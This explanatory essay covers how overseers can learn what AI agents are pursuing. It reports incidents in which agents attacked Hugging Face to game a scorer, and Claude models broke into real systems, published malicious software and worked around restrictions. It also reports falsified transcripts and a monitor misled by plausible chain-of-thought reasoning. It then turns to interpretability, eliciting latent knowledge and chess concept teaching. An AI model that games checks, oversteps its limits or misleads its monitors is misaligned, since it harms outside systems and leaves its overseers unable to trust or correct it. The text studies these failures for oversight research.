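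METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could get past one of its checks. They had worked out within hours what the flags should be, but they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises OpenAI's early account, in which the agents seemed to be after the answers.

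As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have received full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

The agents were assigned to break into a program through a particular weakness, but they worked instead on getting a pass from the scorer, and spent much of their time finding out how the scorer worked. The agents often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

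OpenAI had already seen a symptom on 4 July, when agents put so much load on an internal service that it failed. Staff paused several evaluations while they fixed a security flaw, and approved a restart on 7 July. They could fix the flaw without knowing what the agents had been trying to achieve. By 8 July, new agents were misusing the same service.

### How investigators inferred the aim

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the analysis.

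To find out why agents had joined the attack, they took the 100 that joined during the busiest hour and had the model label the reasons that appeared in each one's reasoning. An agent could have several:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
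| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the software it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The model classed the scorer as the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or records as the main reason for about 30. The two are hard to separate because a record of another agent's attempt might also show how the scorer had evaluated it.

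The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, and they list several reasons for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and it described one clearly deceptive act without calling it deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as tests. Agents that joined in one busy hour may also not be typical of all 700.

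The agents' actions are stronger evidence than the labels. Before the attack, most of their joint work had gone into making cheating look legitimate. Many had also concluded that their exercises were impossible, and if so, there was no proper solution to steal. The exact percentages are doubtful, but the scorer was probably the main target.

Some agents gave up their own chance of getting a pass from the scorer to run experiments that would help the others. One with a large budget left hesitated and then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. METR did not investigate this.

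### How training on a score can change the problem

Developers often train agents much as they train models on human ratings, but with an automated scorer grading each attempt. Training reinforces attempts that score well, whether or not they meet the success criterion.

Impossible tasks make this much worse. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at one, working honestly and failing in 990 and cheating in the other ten. If the scorer misses six of the cheats, those six are the only attempts that earn a reward. Training on this task can then reinforce only cheating, even though the agent cheated just 1% of the time. If the task had been solvable and 300 honest attempts had passed, honest work would have earned 98% of the rewards. The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues had a similar flaw, since most of its questions were unanswerable and the model learned to sound convincing.

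In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The assessment also describes a small example from training, in which Claude Mythos 5 worked out that the answer to a question was 7 but gave 6 because the answer key probably listed 6. The model was supposed to find the right answer, but it tried to match the key instead.

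A classifier flagged 2–3% of Mythos 5's training attempts because the model had recognised a constraint and then justified working around it. In 42% of those cases, it had reasoned that the tests would not check the constraint. Such attempts did not become more common during training, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding them.

There is better evidence that learning to cheat can lead to more serious misbehaviour. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested nine models in it. Eight ordinary models never attacked, but the ninth, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flawed scoring, attacked in 38% of runs. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an earlier Anthropic study, from November 2025, in which an experimental model trained on real coding tasks began hiding its intentions and sabotaging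 safety tools without being trained to do either.

These experiments make it plausible that training on flawed scores contributed to the July incident, but they don't establish that it did. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### Claude's milder departures and their causes

A system can also keep working on the assigned problem but ignore the limits set on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, it met a restriction and worked around it when it could have stopped. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the practical impact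 was minimal and regards these cases as much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

Someone who asks for a dataset normally means "without breaking any rules to get it", even if they don't say so. If that condition was part of the assigned problem, Claude solved a different, easier one.

The September assessment attributes the more serious incidents to recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, which means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It suspects that some models are more prone than others to break out of a test environment mainly because they learned to exploit flawed scoring.

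Having no way to give up also seems to have played a part. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own exercise impossible. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a configuration mistake prevented it from doing so, and it went on to break into an outsider's system. In a different incident, an internal research model lost access to its target. Anthropic replayed this second incident with an added instruction that allowed the model to end an impossible task without penalty. When the replay started at the point where the target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. When it started later, with the model already debating whether the internet it had reached was real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

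### Asking the system

Asking a system what it is working on is the simplest way to find out, but a language model's answer may not draw on whatever caused its behaviour. The model produces answers about itself like any other text, from the conversation so far and from patterns it learned in training, and training may have favoured answers that sound good.

Anthropic tested this on its own incidents by cutting a transcript at a chosen point, adding a question, and collecting many answers. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

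Soon after Mythos 5 committed to this plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure was about 15%, and it was close to zero by the time Mythos 5 published the package, although the evidence that the internet was real had not weakened. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when it was told that its answer would stay private (27% against 13%).

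The wording of a question can matter as much as its timing. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. When researchers asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that the permission did not.

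A model's actions can also differ from its answers about what it would do. When the researchers asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 cases. It carried on anyway in 210 of those 225, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

These results show that the answers are unreliable, but not how often they are right, because nobody knows what the model "really" believed. The results led Anthropic to change its July conclusion that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

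An agent's report of its results is easier to check than its report of what it was aiming at, because overseers can measure results more directly. If an agent claims that its new training method makes a model 20% more accurate, an overseer can measure the gain and catch any exaggeration. Self-reports can still be accurate, as when Claude told Sumner that it had not settled the Riemann hypothesis.

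### Reading the chain of thought

A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before an answer or action. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) likens it to thinking aloud and reports that OpenAI now examines it much more closely. The chain of thought should be more informative than an answer given afterwards, because the model uses it to decide what to do next. But much of the computation never appears in the text, and a model can choose an action before writing reasons for it.

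The chain of thought is the main reason anyone knows about the agents' interest in the scorer in the July incident. METR noticed that agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned about their reasoning, as though no scorer would look at it. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought. If so, developers who started rewarding innocent-looking reasoning might lose this source of evidence.

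The reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 was much more misleading, because it explained away evidence that the model could interpret correctly. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised this in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions, described the evidence as part of the simulation for 72%, and ignored the question for the rest.

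Its reasoning also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic tested on the transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not, so a plausible explanation can leave an overseer worse informed than no explanation.

To test whether Mythos 5's supposed belief that it was in a simulation explained its behaviour, Anthropic went back to the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The model's reasoning then mentioned that the internet might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. The supposed belief was evidently not why it continued. Only a blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

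The internal research model gave a different result. Near the end of its incident, it had stopped after recognising the name of a real company. When the researchers replayed this moment without changes, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when they began it with a statement that the situation was simulated. Although the two models had roughly equal abilities, statements in the chain of thought about whether the situation was real had a large effect on this model's behaviour and little effect on the other's.

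### Translating internal activity into words

Researchers can also study what happens inside a model, without relying on what it writes. A language model represents each piece of text it processes as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of turning activations into words.

A *natural language autoencoder* translates an activation into a description in ordinary language, then tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description has preserved. Even a close match doesn't prove that every sentence in the description is true, because the description could include an invented detail that was ignored when the activation was rebuilt.

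The *Jacobian lens* is a method for finding patterns of activity in a model that make particular words more likely to appear later. (In mathematics, a Jacobian is a table showing how small changes in each input affect each output.) If slightly strengthening one pattern raised the chance of the word "scorer" from 2% to 5% and hardly affected other words, the lens would connect that pattern with "scorer". This could reveal words the model was close to producing but had not produced, though it would not help with a distinction for which humans have no word.

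Anthropic applied natural language autoencoders to the Mythos 5 incident. For 234 actions, the model explicitly described the environment as simulated in its chain of thought. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. For example, while the model wrote about a simulated payment page, the autoencoder's output described a real one that had loaded.

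The researchers also used a simpler tool, the *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Activations resembling those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly more common when the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text). Both results are consistent with the model having doubts that it did not write down.

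But neither result shows how accurate the tools are. Interpreting the 19% requires knowing how often the autoencoder describes an environment as real when the model is in a simulation. Some descriptions may also have a harmless explanation. In 4% of Mythos 5's reassuring answers to follow-up questions, the autoencoder repeatedly gave descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the descriptions may only summarise the text.

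It calls these findings weak evidence and still trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That seems reasonable for now, although the chain of thought misled it in July. Researchers could test all three methods by secretly training models to pursue various known problems and measuring how often each method identified the right one.

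### Tests that do not depend on an explanation

Changing the situation can reveal what a system is responding to, even if its explanations are unreliable. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of runs. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour evidently depended on permission rather than on whether the company was real, which fits what it had written in its reasoning.

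The July investigators could not run this kind of test on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Their conclusion about the agents' aim is therefore based on the records.

Restating the assigned problem can help too, but the effect wears off. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately 90% of the time, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Instructions given only at the start of a task that lasts for days are probably not enough.

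Developers could also include tasks that they know to be impossible. An agent that passes one cannot have solved the assigned problem. ExploitGym contained many impossible exercises, but only by accident. If the agents had known that nobody would check their methods, they could have handed in the flags, and OpenAI would have seen excellent scores. Staff would have had reason for suspicion only if they had known which exercises were impossible.

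## Machine concepts that people can learn and those they may not

Any of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have explained its problem in a sentence, such as "We want to know how the scorer works." An honest system would find it harder to explain a problem that depended on a concept people lack, because people might not be able to learn the concept.

Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because people have studied the game for centuries and programs have long played it better than any person.

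### Chess ideas taught to four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program that human players don't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles.

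Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that AlphaZero represents a concept as a direction in its activations, the numbers its network computes. To find concepts, they started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. Their different choices probably reflected something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

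For each position, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with others it had considered and rejected. They looked for the simplest formula, based on the activations, that scored the chosen continuation higher at every step. Suppose the network described each position with only three numbers:

| | After one move | After two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen continuation | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 1 |
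| Rejected continuation | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 0 |

The first number is higher for the chosen continuation both times, and neither of the others is. The method would therefore keep the first number and ignore the rest. If other positions where that number rises call for similar plans, it may stand for a useful idea. (The real network has up to 16,384 numbers in a layer.)

Many of the formulas described familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers filtered them for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained this student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Fifty passes through a small set of examples could improve the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training, and much more than practice on random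 positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the formulas.

The researchers tested novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games described a concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 after both filters. The test is indirect because it uses AlphaZero's network to analyse human games. It can show that an idea is unusual in human play, but not that no human player has ever thought of it.

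One surviving concept includes a puzzle in which White has to develop a bishop. The grandmaster moved it straight to e3, a natural choice. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, tempting Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move looks harmless but weakens the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points of material for six by the conventional count. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6, but in a losing position if it isn't.

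Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, different from the other players', with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved a new set based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
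|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper prints +6 for the fourth player, which doesn't match its counts.)

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%, but the test was very small. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Each concept had only four puzzles, so one lucky guess changes the score for that concept by 25 percentage points. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still probably not be due to chance, but the evidence would be much weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

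The experiment also had no comparison group. Players may have improved partly because they realised that these puzzles reward strange-looking moves, which would help with any of AlphaZero's ideas. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that players at this level look for such moves anyway. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts would have shown how much of the improvement was specific to the concepts being taught.

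It is also hard to say what the players learned. The concept in the bishop puzzle also covers a position in which White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues loosely describe the concept as using tactical threats to achieve long-term aims, and admit that the similarity between the two puzzles may not be clear. They found statistical links between the concept and familiar ideas, such as gaining space. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. So people may learn to use a concept that nobody can state, much as some of the ophthalmologists may have learned to tell men's eyes from women's through practice alone.

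Sometimes finding AlphaZero's move would be only part of what an overseer needs, because a person who can do that still may not know when the idea behind the move would fail. The people in the experiment also already knew the problem, since the aim in chess is always to win, and were taught better ways to solve it.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be recovered from AlphaZero's activations, which suggests that it shares many concepts with people. A different chess network seems to have less in common with human thinking in its deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues detected ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift towards alien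 representations. A more ordinary explanation is that the network has to turn the position into a move and drops information it no longer needs.

### AI teachers of science

Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles partly because puzzles don't require a shared language. Krenn and Champion want something closer to a human teacher. They doubt that looking inside a machine is the best way to learn from it, since people learn from one another by talking, not by examining each other's brains. People have limited memory and think slowly, so they need simplified models. A machine with more memory and speed might never need those models, so the teacher would have to find them.

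Krenn and Champion's Teacher AI would set exercises, draw diagrams, make up new examples of the same idea, and use the same tools as scientists, such as simulators of quantum circuits. They wrote in early 2026 that they had seen no practical effort to build one.

Theseus, a program that Krenn's group introduced in 2021, is evidence that better presentation can help. It represents quantum optics experiments as graphs, meaning dots joined by lines, and simplifies them as far as it can. Earlier computer-designed experiments usually took weeks to understand, but Krenn and Champion say that people can usually understand Theseus's designs immediately. In one case, the researchers saw why a solution worked for particles with two possible states and extended it to particles with more. This approach needs solutions that still work well after simplification, and some of the gravitational-wave detectors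 did not.

Someone also has to check that the lessons are true. AlphaZero was the source of both the lessons and the answers used to mark the tests, which is reasonable in chess because its moves win games. If an AI system taught a new physical theory and also marked the exercises, students might only learn to agree with it. Checking their answers against an independent simulator or a real experiment would be safer.

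The proposal is mainly about explaining solutions. Exercises for explaining a problem would have to test whether students could recognise new examples of it and say what would count as an answer. Mathematicians in 1750 could probably have passed such a test on the Riemann hypothesis after a few years of lessons, since students today learn the theory it requires.

### Questions that do not fit the system's concepts

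A teacher is only useful if its explanations reflect what the system has worked out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why training might produce a teacher whose explanations only sound as if they do.

In one thought experiment, an AI system operates a high-security vault to protect a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera would show after each possible plan. The plans are often too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video. The video might show the diamond in place because the system stops a thief, or because the thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the predictor must have taken the trick into account. People would therefore like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

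Developers could add a part that answers questions, called the *reporter*, and train it on simple cases where people know the answer. The trouble is that two very different reporters would do well:

- A *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

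Suppose people answer all 1,000 training questions correctly. Both reporters score 1,000, so the scores give no reason to prefer the translator. If people get ten answers wrong, the simulator repeats their mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the translator scores 990. Now suppose a thief fools the camera with a perfect picture. The translator outputs the answer that the diamond is gone, while the simulator outputs the answer that it is safe.

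Differences between human and AI concepts make this harder to fix. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator only has to find which point contains the diamond. If the predictor works with atoms or quantum fields, translation takes many more steps. The human simulator gets no more complicated, because it only needs a model of how people think. Penalising complicated reporters, an obvious remedy, could therefore favour the simulator.

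Another remedy is to teach people more, so that they can judge harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that methods such as debate work as well as anyone could hope. Even then, explaining everything the predictor has learned could take far more computing than training it did. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might be much more expensive to train, which would tempt developers to do without the explanation.

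People could also try to adopt the predictor's model of the world as their own, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code that runs our universe. We might need years to find ourselves in it, though that could still be much quicker than discovering the code through science.

This is a worst-case analysis. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, so they haven't shown that real reporters would behave this way. They also think neat differences between human and machine concepts, such as a machine using atoms where people use objects, are unlikely in practice. They worry more about messy differences, where people wouldn't recognise the machine's concepts as concepts at all.

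The question about the diamond is deliberately easy to understand. Christiano and colleagues ask only about concrete facts in the world, not about what an AI system is trying to do. Asking which problem a system is pursuing is harder to oversee. Researchers can supply the right answer only for systems they have trained to pursue a known problem, and for some systems people might have no words for the right answer. A human simulator would then name whichever problem people found most plausible, and the overseer would have no reason to doubt it.

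### Representations without a human counterpart

An *internal representation* is a pattern of activity inside a model that stands for a distinction and affects what the model does. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether language models have representations that no human concept adequately describes. They call these *xeno-representations* and the study of them *xeno-interpretability*.

Researchers can locate a representation without knowing what it means. They have located one if they can find it repeatedly, measure when it is active, and change the model's behaviour consistently by strengthening or suppressing it. The concept in the bishop puzzle is partly like this, because researchers know which direction in AlphaZero's activations it corresponds to but can describe it only loosely. However, a grandmaster seems to have learned some of it, so it isn't a clear case of a xeno-representation.

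Pierucci and colleagues imagine a pattern in a model that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that doesn't end as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. In each case, something overturns an expectation. The model might be tracking a more exact similarity, for which "overturned expectation" is only the closest human description. All the xeno-representations in the paper, including this one, are invented.

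The best reason to take seriously the possibility that AI systems have concepts people lack is that the usual way of searching could not reveal them. Researchers usually choose a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and search for activity in the model that goes with it. Schut and colleagues showed that another approach is possible by starting from AlphaZero's choices instead of a list of human ideas.

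Pierucci and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI agents learned to cooperate using codes that worked very well but were hard for people to interpret. In another experiment, agents that started with human language drifted away from it when researchers rewarded them only for completing the task. These results are weaker evidence, because a code can be unreadable and still stand for ordinary things.

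It isn't clear when a concept counts as having no human counterpart. Lacking a word for it is not enough. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and English speakers can easily understand the distinction. It is also not enough that nobody has the concept yet, since complex numbers were unknown in 1400 and students now learn about them at school or university. The paper's definition seems to cover both concepts that people haven't learned and concepts that they never could, and the difference is important for an overseer.

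If xeno-representations exist, safety tests may miss some causes of a model's behaviour, because the tests are designed to detect things people can name, such as deception or power seeking. An honest system that couldn't translate a concept could still report which situations activate the representation, which familiar concepts are similar, and what changes when researchers suppress it. If suppressing the representation stopped an agent from deleting files, for example, an overseer could act on that without knowing what the representation meant.

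### What the counting argument shows

Pierucci and colleagues also use a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor to show that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than people could ever describe. They treat a property as a set of internal states, such as all the states in which the model represents Paris.

A description is a finite string of symbols, so people could in principle put all descriptions in a numbered list, with the shortest first. Suppose that the model has infinitely many states, also numbered. Now define a new property. State 1 has it only if description 1 does not apply to state 1, state 2 has it only if description 2 does not apply to state 2, and so on. The new property differs from each description on the list in at least one state, so nothing on the list describes it. (The definition itself isn't on the list, because it refers to the whole list and so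 belongs to a richer language.)

The mathematics is right, but real networks have only finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a network with N states still has 2ᴺ possible properties, most of which would take far too long to describe.

A network with ten units that are each either on or off has 1,024 states. A property is either true or false of each state, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, which is roughly two lines of text, so fewer than one property in 8 million has a description that short. Any property can still be described by listing "yes" or "no" for every state. That list has only 1,024 entries for ten units, but for 300 units it would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

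Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states, like a random selection of phone numbers, and a model would have no use for them. The important question is whether a trained model uses any properties that lack a human counterpart. Counting properties can't settle this question, which Pierucci and colleagues call empirical.

The argument also seems to use the wrong test, because a property can have a finite description that nobody understands. A trained model is a finite computer file, so people can describe any property it computes by referring to the file. "The states in which unit 512 is above 0.3" is a finite description, even if nobody knows what unit 512 stands for. Any xeno-representation that researchers managed to locate would therefore have a finite description too. An overseer needs a description that people can understand, and the argument doesn't show how many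 properties have one.

### Whether some problems are closed to human minds

Suppose that researchers did find a concept nobody understood. Philosophers disagree about whether a good enough teacher could always explain it.

In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that some problems may be beyond human minds. A mind is *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. McGinn's main example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. In his view, this property is part of the natural world, but people can't grasp it through introspection or by studying the brain.

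The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people have some hope of solving, from mysteries, which exceed their abilities. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. Since human minds are also a product of biology, Chomsky expects them to have limits of their own.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. The idea draws on the theory of computation. A general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, so a better computer can be faster or have more memory but cannot do a fundamentally new kind of computation. Deutsch thinks that people have reached a similar threshold for explanation, and that although more advanced beings might think faster or remember more, people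 could use technology to catch up.

These views lead to different predictions about an honest AI system that tries to explain the problem it works on. If McGinn and Chomsky are right, people might sometimes fail to understand the problem however well the system taught them. The system could still train them to use its answers, much as a rat that can't grasp prime numbers could be trained to turn at lamps placed at every prime-numbered junction in a maze. The rat would run that maze perfectly but get lost in a new one without lamps. People would likewise pass exercises that resembled their lessons but fail unfamiliar ones, and further lessons wouldn't help.

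People can state the problem of consciousness, so if McGinn is right, they lack only the solution. With other problems, they might be unable to grasp a concept in the question itself, and then they couldn't understand what the system was working on.

If Deutsch is right, the system can always explain its problem in the end. Students who didn't understand would need a better explanation or more time.

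Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. Suppose an AI system does 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations to produce an answer. A person with a pencil, doing one per second, could repeat them in about 32 million years and get the same answer without learning why it was right. Deutsch would agree that this isn't understanding. He thinks people come to understand things by guessing at explanations and criticising them. But the claim that people can eventually guess every explanation is about human creativity, and the theory of computation doesn't establish it.

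The comparison with rats doesn't settle the question either, because people can write things down, invent notation and deliberately learn new concepts. Perhaps any mind that can do this has no further limits of the kind Chomsky describes. People have also come to understand ideas far from everyday experience, such as curved space-time.

Experiments can't easily settle the dispute, because although learning a concept shows that it wasn't closed to people, failing to learn it may only mean that they needed more time. The grandmasters failed to improve on five of the 13 chess concepts, but they had so few puzzles and so little time to study that this is no evidence that any concept was beyond them. Researchers could learn more by teaching one concept to many people in several different ways and testing them on new cases. Scores that stopped rising despite better teaching and more time would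 be some evidence for closure, while steady improvement would count against it, at least for that concept.

### Explanations that take too long

Even if Deutsch is right, limits on time and memory can prevent people from understanding a system when they need to. A mathematician who spent a week on each of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October would need almost 14 years to read them. Fourteen mathematicians could read them all in a year, but each would know only a fraction of the results and have to trust the others about the rest.

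Human memory is a problem even with a single explanation. Paper and computers can store an explanation of any length, but understanding it may require seeing how its many parts work together. Someone who has forgotten the start of a proof by the time they reach the end can confirm that every step is valid without seeing why the theorem is true. A good teacher can help by grouping the parts into larger ideas, but some subjects may not allow this, and more storage won't help much with those.

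Deutsch expects technology to extend human memory and speed, and the editors in Chiang's story hope for something similar. But that technology doesn't exist yet, and if it relied on AI, someone would have to oversee that AI too.

An overseer who has to decide today whether an agent may continue cannot use an explanation that takes three years to learn, so for that decision the problem is effectively closed to them. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that people may sometimes have to contain and control a system before they understand it.

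The dispute matters more for what happens after people restrict a system they don't understand. If Deutsch is right, they can expect to understand it eventually, so the restriction can be temporary. If McGinn and Chomsky are right, they may never understand it, and would have to choose between forbidding its work permanently and allowing work they will never understand.
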